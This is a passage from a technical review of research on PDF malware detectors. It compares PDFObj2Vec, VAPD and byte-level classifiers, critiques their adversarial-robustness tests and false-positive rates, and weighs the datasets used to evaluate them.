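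The strongest later evidence comes from *VAPD* (2025), in which Liu, Ming and colleagues ran an adaptive version of EvadeML against a robustly trained network with the same accuracy and training time as Robust A+B+E. The attack evaded the network more than half the time, close to the 56% that Chen and colleagues reached. Liu, Ming and colleagues also object that the training method is too demanding for all but small networks, and that someone has to define the properties by hand for each new file type. Chen and colleagues had expected newer techniques to overcome the limit on network size.

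Both later tests come from one group at Wuhan University, which used the verified network as a baseline for its own detectors. Testers making such a comparison only have to show that the baseline does worse, so they have little reason to keep improving an attack until it succeeds on every file. The tests therefore probably overestimate the network's remaining robustness.

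## Detectors built on object graphs, anomaly models and byte statistics

In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu and colleagues in Wuhan argue that the earlier defenses by Tong and colleagues and Chen and colleagues addressed the wrong problem, because they hardened the training of their detectors but kept the fragile features of PDFrate and Hidost. An attacker can change whether a structural path is present by inserting one object, and a list of paths captures little about how the objects in a file work together.

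Earlier results support this only in part. Recording only whether each PDFrate feature was zero or nonzero was enough to stop EvadeML, so the choice of features matters. But retraining alone raised SL2013's robustness from 16% to 96% with the same 6,087 features. VAPD, the group's own second detector of 2025, also keeps the 3,514 structural paths that Chen and colleagues used and changes the model instead.

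### PDFObj2Vec: objects as text, references as a graph

PDFObj2Vec, the detector Liu and colleagues present in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, adapts a method for analyzing ordinary programs. Analysts often split a suspicious program into blocks of instructions and draw a graph of the jumps between them. PDFObj2Vec treats each PDF object as a block and each reference as a jump.

They begin with their own parser, Poir, because malformed malware often defeats existing ones. Poir scans the file for objects instead of relying on the file's index of them. It repairs damage by closing unterminated strings and lists and inserting an empty object wherever a reference points to a missing one. In a test on both of the group's file collections, about 65,000 PDFs in all, Poppler (the parser behind Hidost) stopped with an error on 632 files, the best of the six existing parsers on 238, and Poir on none.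 The test doesn't show whether Poir repairs a file in the same way as the victim's PDF reader, and an attacker could still exploit any difference.

Poir then rewrites each object in a form that resembles assembly language. Object 1 of the four-object example file becomes:

```
1-0   /Type            name   /Catalog
1-0   /OpenAction      dict   (blank)
1-0   /OpenAction/S    name   /JavaScript
1-0   /OpenAction/JS   ref    2-0
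1-0   /Pages           ref    3-0
```

Each line gives the object's number and version, a key, the type of its value, and the value itself. To limit the vocabulary, Liu and colleagues keep only the key and the type for the language model. Object 1 becomes a sentence of five words:

```
Type_name  OpenAction_dict  OpenAction/S_name  OpenAction/JS_ref  Pages_ref
```

The model therefore never receives the script, or even the value "JavaScript". It can learn that opening the document triggers an action whose script is in a separate object. Hidost's path /OpenAction/JS already captured most of this. The type adds information because harmless files sometimes contain a short script directly in the entry, which would give OpenAction/JS_str.

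A language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. The best version uses BERT, a neural network for text. The group trained it from scratch on PDF objects to predict hidden words and to predict whether one object refers to another.

The embeddings become the nodes of a graph whose edges are the references. A graph neural network then updates every node twice, using the rule

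new vector of a node = N((1 + ε) × its old vector + sum of its neighbors' vectors)

where N is a small neural network and ε is a number learned in training. In the example, this lets information pass between the script in object 2 and the OpenAction entry that launches it. The network finally combines the nodes into one verdict for the file.

Liu and colleagues trained this classifier on 70% of the Contagio files. On the rest, it was 99.93% accurate and had a false positive rate of 0.07%, or roughly 2 false alarms on about 2,700 benign files. The undefended network in Chen and colleagues' experiments had the same false positive rate. On an extended collection of 21,000 newer malicious files and 24,000 benign ones, the classifier's accuracy was 96.62% and its false positive rate was 4.77%.

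Liu and colleagues got the 96.62% accuracy after training BERT on 65,000 files that included the extended collection, so the language model had already learned from most of the test files, though without their labels. When they trained it on the 20,000 Contagio files alone, accuracy on the extended collection was 94.40% and the FPR was 8.60%. These results are a better guide to how the detector would perform on files that appear after its release.

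The paper doesn't report how long the detector takes per file. BERT has to process every object, and a long document can have thousands, so the detector is probably much slower than one that looks up paths.

### The 100% robustness claim

Liu and colleagues report that PDFObj2Vec kept "100% adversarial robustness" against the most powerful realizable attacks. They tested it against four attacks, only one of which produced working files.

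| Attack | Malicious files attacked | Working files? | Searches against PDFObj2Vec? | Still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on references | not stated | no | yes, using its gradients | 98% |
| Genetic search over the graph | not stated | no | yes, using its scores | 99% |
| Random noise added to embeddings | not stated | no | only by checking the label | 100% |
| Reverse mimicry | 500 starting files | yes | no | 100% |

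The gradient attack used exact knowledge of the model and could add or remove up to 1,000 references between objects. It did not change the objects' text and could not change their embeddings, which are the detector's main novelty. In a real PDF, a reference is an entry in an object, so removing one also changes that object's text and embedding. The attack could therefore produce graphs that match no file, while leaving the word OpenAction/JS_ref unchanged.

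The genetic search could also insert and delete whole objects, but stopped after 1,000 queries per file. The noise attack changed embeddings directly, which no attacker can do. Liu and colleagues describe it as non-adaptive.

The 100% claim therefore rests on reverse mimicry, which doesn't interact with the detector. Liu and colleagues checked the files in a sandbox but don't say how many of the 500 attempts produced a working file. They also didn't run EvadeML, which would have searched for working files that evade this detector.

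The result was also fragile. The detector caught 42% of the reverse mimicry files with BERT trained on the smaller collection and all of them with the larger one. When the developers kept the larger collection but replaced the graph network with a plain average of the embeddings, the detector caught none. Accuracy on ordinary Contagio files stayed at 99.92%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the graph is essential. That seems plausible, since averaging a few malicious objects with hundreds of harmless ones dilutes their effect. But a swing from 100% to zero also suggests that the 500 test files are so similar that they tend to pass or fail together, in which case they amount to far fewer independent tests.

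OpenAI's general-purpose model text-embedding-3 is another example of how high accuracy doesn't ensure robustness. It had the best accuracy of all the embeddings, 99.99% on Contagio and 97.31% on the extended files. It resisted the gradient attack on 93% of files, but its rate against reverse mimicry was only 32%.

### Which rival figures were rerun

The paper says that earlier detectors with comparable robustness have a false positive rate "71 times higher". This is true only of Tong and colleagues' detector, which has a rate of 4.96%, compared with 0.07% for the paper's own detector. The rate for Chen and colleagues' network is 27 times higher.

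Liu and colleagues obtained the 4.96% false positive rate by running the released model, a version of Hidost with seven conserved features, on Contagio files. The rerun looks faithful, since its AUC was 99.84%, against 99.82% in the original work. A detector that ranks files this well may not need to flag one benign file in twenty, because the operator could raise its threshold, though it would then miss some malware. A fairer comparison would set all the detectors to the same false positive rate before attacking them.

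Liu and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' released Robust A+B+E model and measured an FPR of 1.89%, the same as in the original experiments. Chen and colleagues' abstract highlights a different network, Robust A+B, with an FPR of 0.56%. Liu and colleagues had good reason to choose Robust A+B+E, because Robust A+B caught no reverse mimicry files. Still, no single network from 2020 had both the lowest FPR and the best robustness, so it would be misleading to compare PDFObj2Vec with a mixture of the two.

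The 50.8% robustness that the paper attributes to Chen and colleagues comes from their own reverse mimicry test. The paper also says their method raised the false positive rate by 1.78%, but the increase for Robust A+B+E over the plain network was 1.82 percentage points. The 1.78% figure is the false positive rate of the monotonic classifier with 100 trees.

The feature-space comparison is less even. Against the older detectors, the gradient attack flipped structural paths and could erase the traces of the script, but against PDFObj2Vec it could only rearrange references. Liu and colleagues allowed a thousand changes in both attacks, but changing the evidence itself helps an attacker more than changing the links around it. The 98% for PDFObj2Vec and the zero for Robust A+B+E are therefore not directly comparable.

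### VAPD: learning what normal files look like

VAPD addresses a different weakness, which is that malware changes constantly and developers have few examples of new kinds. Benign PDFs are plentiful and fairly regular, so Liu, Ming and colleagues trained a model to reproduce them and treated a poor reproduction as a sign of malice. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Using a Two-Stage Machine Learning Algorithm* had described a related approach that used a separate anomaly model for each type of object.

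The model is a variational autoencoder. One half, the encoder, compresses a file's 3,514 path features into 16 numbers, and the other half, the decoder, tries to restore the original features from them. With so few numbers in between, it can restore only patterns that are common in its training data. Training minimizes

Σ(x − x′)² + ½ Σ(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

where x is an original feature and x′ its restored value. The encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each of the 16 numbers, and the decoder works from a random draw around the mean. The second sum keeps these draws close to a standard bell curve, which discourages the model from memorizing individual files.

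Suppose a model trained on benign documents reconstructs the features of the four-object file. /Pages/Count is 1, and the model reconstructs it as 0.98, for a squared error of 0.0004. /OpenAction/JS is also 1, but it is rare in benign files, so the model reconstructs it as 0.1, for a squared error of 0.81. VAPD averages these errors over all the features and compares the result with a threshold.

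This alone flagged too many benign files, so the group added a small neural network that classifies the 16 numbers directly. The final score is a weighted sum of the two parts:

| Version | FPR | Adaptive EvadeML: still detected | Reverse mimicry: still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 8.19% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Autoencoder and classifier | 0.85% | 94% | 89% |

The classifier cut false alarms on the 2,698 benign test files from about 221 to 23, but it also reduced robustness somewhat. Used alone, it was accurate on ordinary files but quickly evaded. VAPD thus has to balance robustness against false alarms, as the earlier defenses do, though its trade-off is better than that of Robust A+B+E, which raised about 51 false alarms.

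The paper describes VAPD as trained only on benign files, but it is better described as an anomaly model combined with an ordinary classifier. The classifier, which reached an F1 score of 99% by itself, presumably trained on labeled malware, because a network can't learn to separate two classes from examples of one. The developers also used malicious training files to set the threshold. VAPD's results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that malware can be detected without training examples of it.

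### Four attacks on VAPD

Liu, Ming and colleagues tested VAPD more thoroughly than PDFObj2Vec. They included a search that used VAPD's own scores and produced working files.

| Attack | Malicious files attacked | Working files? | Searches against VAPD? | VAPD: still detected | Robust A+B+E: still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | Contagio test set (3,448) | no | yes, using its gradients | 9.6% | 0% |
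| MalGAN | Contagio test set (3,448) | no | yes, using its labels | 100% | 99.2% |
| Adaptive EvadeML | 500 | yes | yes, using its scores | 94% | 44% |
| Reverse mimicry | 500 | yes | no | 89% | 53% |

The EvadeML result is the most informative. The attack could move the script and spread its edits over many subtrees, and it failed on 94% of the files. But Chen and colleagues had designed those two edits to evade their own detectors. Liu, Ming and colleagues guided the search with VAPD's scores without adding any edits aimed at VAPD. They also spent four weeks on six detectors, whereas Chen and colleagues had spent three weeks on Robust A+B+E alone, so a longer search might have found more evasive files.

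The gradient attack evaded VAPD on about 90% of the files, so most malware has similar feature lists that VAPD scores as normal. Many of those lists may describe files without a working exploit. VAPD may have detected the other 10% because of limits in the attack, since two parts of VAPD can interfere with gradients. The decoder uses random draws, which make the gradient noisy. The developers also rounded the average error to three decimal places before computing the score, so small changes may not affect the score. The paper doesn't explain how the attack handled the randomness or the rounding.

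MalGAN's complete failure against VAPD is weaker evidence. Liu, Ming and colleagues attribute it to VAPD being hard to imitate, but an attacker who knows the model doesn't need to imitate it. When they retrained VAPD on binarized PDFrate features, MalGAN failed on only 770 files, or 22% if they attacked the same 3,448. This result supports the argument that features matter, although the credit goes to Hidost's existing paths rather than to any new features.

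Reverse mimicry got about 53 of the 500 files past VAPD without any search. An attacker could try many benign documents as hosts and keep the combinations that VAPD restores best. Nobody has tested this version of the attack.

All the competing detectors in this comparison were rerun. They included PDFrate, Hidost, Robust A+B+E and six anomaly models, but not Tong and colleagues' detector or a monotonic classifier, which had done about as well as Robust A+B+E against reverse mimicry in 2020. The two Wuhan papers also don't compare VAPD with PDFObj2Vec.

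Liu, Ming and colleagues retrained PDFrate and Hidost on 5,554 malicious files from a public collection of evasive malware. PDFrate's detection of reverse mimicry files rose from 14% to 87%, but its FPR reached 57% on newer files. Hidost's detection barely improved. They take this as evidence against retraining. However, the files came from other people's collection of hard-to-classify samples, not from attacks on these two detectors. Iterative retraining, which had worked well for Hidost, instead attacks the current detector in every round.

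### Training cost and locating the payload

Training VAPD took 4 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 84 for Robust A+B+E, which is the source of the claim that VAPD takes 4.8% as long to train. The saving is modest in value because a developer trains the detector only once per update. Chen and colleagues' detectors without verified training also needed only minutes. The longer training of Robust A+B+E produced a proof of robustness, which VAPD lacks.

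VAPD can also point to the suspicious part of a file, which none of the earlier defenses in this comparison can do. While extracting paths, it records the objects each one passes through. It then compares each feature's error with the average error for benign files, picks the paths with the largest differences, and looks up their objects. In the four-object file, a high error on /OpenAction/JS/Filter would lead an analyst to objects 1 and 2, and so to the script.

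The researchers labeled the malicious objects in their test files by hand and found an average of 2.7 per file. VAPD identified 74.5% of them using the seven most suspicious paths and 28.1% using only the top path. PeePDF, a tool that looks for known signatures, identified 64.1%. In one file, PeePDF flagged the entry that launches the script but missed the compressed object containing the script, which VAPD found. The paper does not report how many harmless objects VAPD flags, which matters to an analyst because every path starts at the root and may cross several objects.

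Outsiders can easily check only some of these results. The released code includes scripts for EvadeML and reverse mimicry, but according to the artifact appendix, the packaged experiments cover only the attacks on feature values. Repeating the other experiments requires building a sandbox cluster and may take more than four weeks. The paper's publication page lists the "Available" and "Functional" badges from the conference's reviewers, but not the badge for reproduced results.

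### Byte statistics and other detectors of 2026

Anvitha (2026), in *Evasion-Resistant PDF Malware Detection Using Statistical Byte-Level Features*, a master's thesis at the University of Dayton, uses statistics of a file's bytes instead of keywords. The detector computes 97 features, such as how random the data are before and after decompression, and feeds them to a random forest. With 10,000 Contagio files, it reached 98.55% accuracy. In 2012, PDFrate made roughly a tenth as many errors on a Contagio set of the same size, so the new detector would need to be much more robust to be worth using.

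The thesis supports its claim of resistance with a short mathematical argument. If an attacker recompresses a stream in a different way, the decompressed content stays the same because the compression is lossless, so features computed from that content can't change. The argument is sound, but it covers only some of the 97 features and only this kind of edit. It doesn't apply if an attacker adds a new stream.

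One of the highest-ranked features appears, from its name, to be the lowest share of printable characters in any decompressed stream. In the four-object file, the only stream is the script, which is plain text, so the value is 1. An ordinary document with an embedded font or image would have a much lower value. Adding one image to the malicious file would lower its value too, because the feature takes the minimum across streams. The detector might still catch the file using other features, but this one is no harder to change than a structural path.

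Anvitha also reports "zero evasion" in a simulation of nine structural edits from an attack by Yudin and colleagues, which searches through sequences of edits. The simulation altered feature values, although Anvitha also implemented all nine edits for real PDFs. The abstract doesn't report running the search against the new detector, which would be the obvious next step. The nine edits also come from an attack on keyword-based detectors.

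Two other 2026 papers offer even less evidence on evasion. *PDFInspect* (Sharmila and Tiwari, 2026) computes more than 170 features from a PDF's metadata, its structure and a graph of the words on each page. Its best classifier was 99.3% accurate on a collection of 262,113 files. Sharmila and Tiwari also claim "10-20% better robustness than baselines" but describe no attack that could have produced this figure. The word graph is an odd basis for such a claim, because an attacker can put any text on a page without changing the exploit.

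Ganapathiyappan, Eswaramoorthy and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced AI-Driven Cybersecurity Solutions*, promise "adversarial resilience" in their subtitle. They combine several tree-based classifiers and report 97.10% accuracy on CIC-Evasive-PDFMal2022, the public collection where the Wuhan group got its evasive files. High accuracy on difficult files is useful, but these files were fixed before the detector existed, so they can't show how an attacker would respond to it.

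### What an adaptive test would need

Most of these tests lack the step Chen and colleagues used to defeat the monotonic classifier, which was to identify what it relied on and give the attack a way to change that.

For PDFObj2Vec, this would mean running a search on real files, guided by the detector's score. The search would insert and rewrite objects, changing their text and references together, and try surrounding the script with objects that make it look ordinary. It would also test files that Poir repairs differently from a PDF reader, since the embedding and the graph both depend on what Poir extracts.

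For VAPD, a tester should remove the rounding from the score and average the gradient over many random draws to see whether the remaining 9.6% survives. To produce working files, the search could start from benign hosts that VAPD restores almost perfectly and leave as few traces of the payload as possible. Testing a byte-level detector requires a search that adds and re-encodes real streams, then recomputes all 97 features from the finished file.

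In each case the attack should continue until running it longer produces no more evasions, and the detectors being compared should have the same FPR. At EvadeML's usual limit of 960 variants per file, testing with 500 starting files can require 480,000 sandbox runs per detector, or 20 days on Xu and colleagues' desktop computer. That workload helps explain why researchers so often replay reverse mimicry, which needs only one set of files for all detectors. An attacker has a much easier task because he can stop at the first file that evades the detector.

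## False alarms and the age of the test files

The false positive rates (FPRs) reported for these defenses are easier to judge as numbers of alarms in real traffic. Of the 100,000 PDFs from a network monitor on which Smutz and Stavrou tested their forests, 273 were malicious. If a detector catches all 273 in such a stream, the share of its alarms that are real is

273 / (273 + 99,727 × FPR)

The table applies this to rates from the earlier sections. Those rates come from Contagio test files, so the results hold only if the network's benign files resemble Contagio's.

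| Detector | FPR | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network; PDFObj2Vec | 0.07% | 70 | 80% |
| Robust A+B | 0.56% | 560 | 33% |
| VAPD | 0.85% | 850 | 24% |
| Robust A+B+E | 1.89% | 1,890 | 13% |
| Hidost with conserved features | 4.96% | 4,950 | 5% |

If an analyst spent five minutes on each false alarm, 70 would take about six hours and 4,950 would take ten weeks of full-time work. When the FPR is 0.27%, about the same as the share of malicious files in the stream, half the alarms are real. All seven of Chen and colleagues' verified networks have a higher FPR than this, but their retrained network (0.15%) and voting ensemble (0.26%) have lower ones.

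Tong and colleagues found that a crude rule, flagging every PDF with JavaScript, would flag about 4% of benign files and miss 14% of malicious ones. Hidost with conserved features raises slightly more false alarms than this rule but misses only 0.25% of Contagio's malware.

The share of real alarms also depends on where the detector runs. Alani and Damiani (2026), in *RIT-PDFMal-2026*, cite a study of about 2 million PDFs on CiteSeerX, a search engine for scientific papers, in which about 2% contained malicious content. If 2% of files were malicious, 78% of Robust A+B's alarms would be real instead of 33%.

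An operator who uses the uncertain verdict has to check the uncertain files as well as those labeled malicious. For the forest trained on Contagio files, that meant checking 1,651 benign files out of the 99,727, equivalent to an FPR of 1.66%. The number fell to 510 (0.51%) for the University forest and 221 (0.22%) for the Contagio forest with 200 local files added. The review load ranged from nearly that of Robust A+B+E to less than half that of Robust A+B. These figures are more trustworthy than those in the table because Smutz and Stavrou measured them on the network traffic.

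### How firm the rates are

Chen and colleagues had only 2,698 benign test files, so a few more or fewer false alarms would noticeably change their false alarm rates. The 95% confidence intervals below show the uncertainty due to chance. They use the exact binomial method, which, with random sampling, gives intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

| Detector | Flagged, of about 2,700 benign files | 95% interval for the FPR | False alarms in the stream |
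|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network; PDFObj2Vec | 2 | 0.01–0.27% | 9–270 |
| Voting ensemble | 7 | 0.10–0.53% | 100–530 |
| Robust A+B | 15 | 0.31–0.92% | 310–910 |
| VAPD | 23 | 0.54–1.28% | 540–1,270 |
| Robust A+B+E | 51 | 1.41–2.48% | 1,410–2,470 |
| Hidost with conserved features | about 134 | 4.2–5.9% | 4,170–5,840 |

Robust A+B almost certainly raises more false alarms than the plain network on files like these, and fewer than Robust A+B+E, which raises fewer than Hidost with conserved features. It is unclear from these data whether Robust A+B is worse than the voting ensemble or better than VAPD, because the smaller differences between its 15 false alarms and the ensemble's seven or VAPD's 23 could easily be chance.

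The 71-fold difference in false positive rate that Liu and colleagues report is even less certain, because it rests on counts of 134 and only 2. Those counts are compatible with any ratio from about 18 to 560.

The test set is also too small to show that a detector's FPR is low enough for many uses. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, note that many malware detection tasks require an FPR below 0.1%, and that it takes large test sets to tell detectors apart at such rates. An FPR of 0.1% would mean about 100 false alarms in the stream, with 73% of all alarms real. Even a detector that flagged none of the 2,698 benign files could have a true FPR of 0.11%, which is above the limit.

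The evasion robustness scores of Tong and colleagues rest on 100 malicious files. For SL2013, the 95% intervals are:

| Training | Robustness against EvadeML | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 16% | 9–25% |
| Feature-space attacks | 62% | 52–72% |
| Conserved features fixed | 87% | 79–93% |
| EvadeML files | 96% | 90–99% |

The gains from each kind of retraining remain clear given these intervals, as does the further gain from holding conserved features fixed. The difference between 87% and 96% is of borderline statistical significance, and the difference between Hidost's scores of 98% and 100% is not statistically significant. The intervals leave out some of the uncertainty, because EvadeML searches randomly and might succeed on different files if run again.

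Chance could easily explain the lead that Chen and colleagues report for Robust A+B+E over the monotonic classifier against reverse mimicry, because they tested only 250 files and each score is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. Their verified results are much more precise. Robust A+B's verified robust accuracy of 91.86% for insertions within one subtree comes from 3,416 files, so it is uncertain by about one point.

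### What is in the Contagio archive

A confidence interval is valid only if the test files are independent, random examples of what the detector will meet, and Contagio's files are neither. They all predate March 2013, when the collection went online. The payloads in the reverse mimicry files of Maiorca and colleagues use flaws catalogued in 2009 and 2010. Chen and colleagues checked their altered files on Windows XP, six years after Microsoft had stopped supporting it. A file that passes this check could have harmed a computer of that era, but it may do nothing on a current one.

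Many malicious PDFs now contain no exploit. Alani and Damiani summarize a 2025 report by the security company Kaspersky, which describes forms that ask for private information, fake CAPTCHA tests, and still images with a play button that lead to a malicious website. An ordinary link is enough to send the reader there. A sandbox that looks for a working exploit can't confirm that such a file is malicious, and a harmful link can have the same structural path as a harmless one. Defenses that protect the traces of a script would probably do little against these files.

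According to Alani and Damiani, Issakhani and colleagues found in 2022 that 44% of the entries in the Contagio archive were duplicates and that 74% of its malicious files exploited only JavaScript and OpenAction. Chen and colleagues used 19,338 of the archive's roughly 20,000 PDFs, so if the 44% figure is right, their data must have included most of the duplicates.

Chen and colleagues put 70% of the files in the training set and don't mention sorting them by date. If the split was random, a test file's only duplicate has about a 70% chance of being in the training set, where the detector can learn its label. Duplicates also make the confidence intervals too narrow, because ten copies of a file provide no more evidence than one.

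A random split also mixes old and new files in both the training and test sets, so the detector never has to classify malware from after its training period. This may partly explain why monotonic classifiers lost only about one point of accuracy on Contagio but 13 points of detection when Incer and colleagues tested on later files. Those files were Windows programs, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that tests on Contagio understate how much defenses reduce a detector's performance.

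### Old detectors on newer files

Liu and colleagues ran both earlier groups' released models on 21,000 malicious and 24,000 benign files, all newer than the Contagio files. The table compares the false positive rates.

| Detector | FPR on Contagio | FPR on newer files | False alarms in the stream at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFObj2Vec | 0.07% | 4.77% | 4,760 |
| Hidost with conserved features | 4.96% | 12.59% | 12,560 |
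| Robust A+B+E | 1.89% | 25.28% | 25,210 |

At the newer rates, between 1% and 5% of the alarms would be real. With 24,000 benign files, sampling error is well under one percentage point, so chance can't explain the increases. The two older detectors also switched order, so a developer who chose the one with the lower Contagio rate would have picked the one that did worse on newer files. PDFObj2Vec's rate on newer files is close to the 4.96% that its developers criticize in the work of Tong and colleagues. Even the version with OpenAI's embedding model, which had the lowest rate of all, flagged 3.58% of the newer benign files.

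The two older detectors still caught 97% of the malware, so age mainly affected their verdicts on benign files. Liu and colleagues suggest that benign PDFs have changed faster than malicious ones. Property E may explain why Robust A+B+E was affected most, since documents that use more features of the format are more likely to contain all the paths of some known malicious file.

These rates are probably higher than an operator would see. Some of the benign files came from a PDF Association corpus of "stressful" PDFs, and the rest included test files and interactive forms, which are likely to be harder to classify than ordinary email attachments. Liu and colleagues also used the old models unchanged, but an operator could retrain them on local files, which greatly reduced false alarms for Smutz and Stavrou.

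### Newer collections

The 21,000 malicious files came from CIC-Evasive-PDFMal2022, the set that Issakhani and colleagues built to correct Contagio's faults. Alani and Damiani give its size as 10,025 files with 32 features each, so Liu and colleagues must have drawn from a source with more files than the published table. In 2023, the developers of PdfRep, a collection of 493,238 files, compared Contagio and the CIC set with samples from VirusTotal and concluded that neither was representative.

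Alani and Damiani's collection, RIT-PDFMal-2026, has 11,102 malicious files that users and partners submitted to VirusTotal between 2017 and 2025, and 13,235 benign files that a crawler downloaded from the web. Their best classifier, a set of boosted trees, wrongly flagged 0.18% of the benign test files and missed 0.9% of the malware. The 0.18% is about 6 of 3,300 files, with a 95% interval of 0.07% to 0.39%.

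Although the files are recent, the experiment has some of the same weaknesses as the experiments on Contagio. The files were split at random, so the classifier trained on malware from the same years as the test files. Alani and Damiani didn't test any evasion attack, and an attacker could easily change some of the features that mattered most. The second most important feature was whether the file contains at least 50 characters of text, and the third was its size. Having no text makes a file more likely to be classified as malicious, but an attacker could add a paragraph, which would also make the file larger.

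EMBER2024 comes closer to real-world conditions. Joyce and colleagues gathered files of six types that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024, including 500 malicious and 500 benign PDFs per week. The training set has 52,000 PDFs from the first 52 weeks, and the test set has 12,000 from the last 12. They discarded near-duplicates within each week but not across weeks, so some test files may closely resemble training files. They also left out files they couldn't clearly label, which makes the test somewhat easier than real traffic.

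The collection also has a challenge set, which includes 805 malicious PDFs that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal detected at first. At least five products without known ties to one another detected each file when VirusTotal scanned it again 30 or more days later. Joyce and colleagues trained boosted trees on general features of the PDFs, such as byte frequencies and text patterns, and measured how well the scores separated the two classes:

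| Malicious test files | Area under the ROC curve | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| Challenge set | 0.907 | 0.784 |

The first measure is the AUC from earlier sections. In random pairs of one benign and one malicious file, the benign file scored higher about 1% of the time in the ordinary test, but 9% of the time with the challenge files. The second measure summarizes the share of alarms that are real at different detection rates, and it depends on how common malware is. Here, 12% of the files were malicious (805 of 6,805). The same detector would have done much worse on this measure in the network stream, where 0.27% were malicious.

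The challenge files are a useful test of hard cases, but their creators didn't adapt them to the classifier under test, so the results can't replace an attack on that classifier. EMBER2024 also doesn't include the PDFs themselves, only their hashes, labels and feature values. A researcher testing a defense based on structural paths would need VirusTotal access to download the files. The PDF test set has 6,000 benign files, so an FPR of 0.1% would correspond to six false alarms, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04% to 0.22%.

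In *Toward Robust Malware Detection*, Huynh, Huynh and Trinh (2026) propose rules for such evaluations, including dated splits, results at an FPR of 0.1% or lower, and separate tests on evasive files. They call EMBER2024 the only current public benchmark that meets all their criteria, but they compared it mainly with collections of Windows programs, not the PDF collections above. Also, one of their criteria is a checklist of practical matters, such as speed and how often to update the detector, which the operator has to complete whichever dataset is used.

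### Evidence from detectors in use

Smutz and Stavrou state that PDFrate runs in real intrusion detection systems. They don't say whether any of those systems uses the uncertain verdict, which they tested only on stored files.

Monotonic classifiers have the best evidence of deployment, though not for PDFs. In an article that discusses Windows malware, Microsoft said it had added them to its Defender antivirus. There is no public evidence that anyone has deployed iterative retraining, conserved features, verified training, PDFObj2Vec or VAPD in a working PDF scanner. Security companies rarely publish how their scanners work, so some may use similar methods.

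EMBER2024's challenge set contains 805 malicious PDFs from a 64-week period that no product on VirusTotal detected when the files were first scanned. That is more than 12 a week, which gives some idea of how often commercial scanners fail, whatever methods they use. The true number may be higher, because Joyce and colleagues could include only files that several products later detected. Some of the 805 might not have harmed a customer, since antivirus software on a computer can also watch what a file does after someone opens it.
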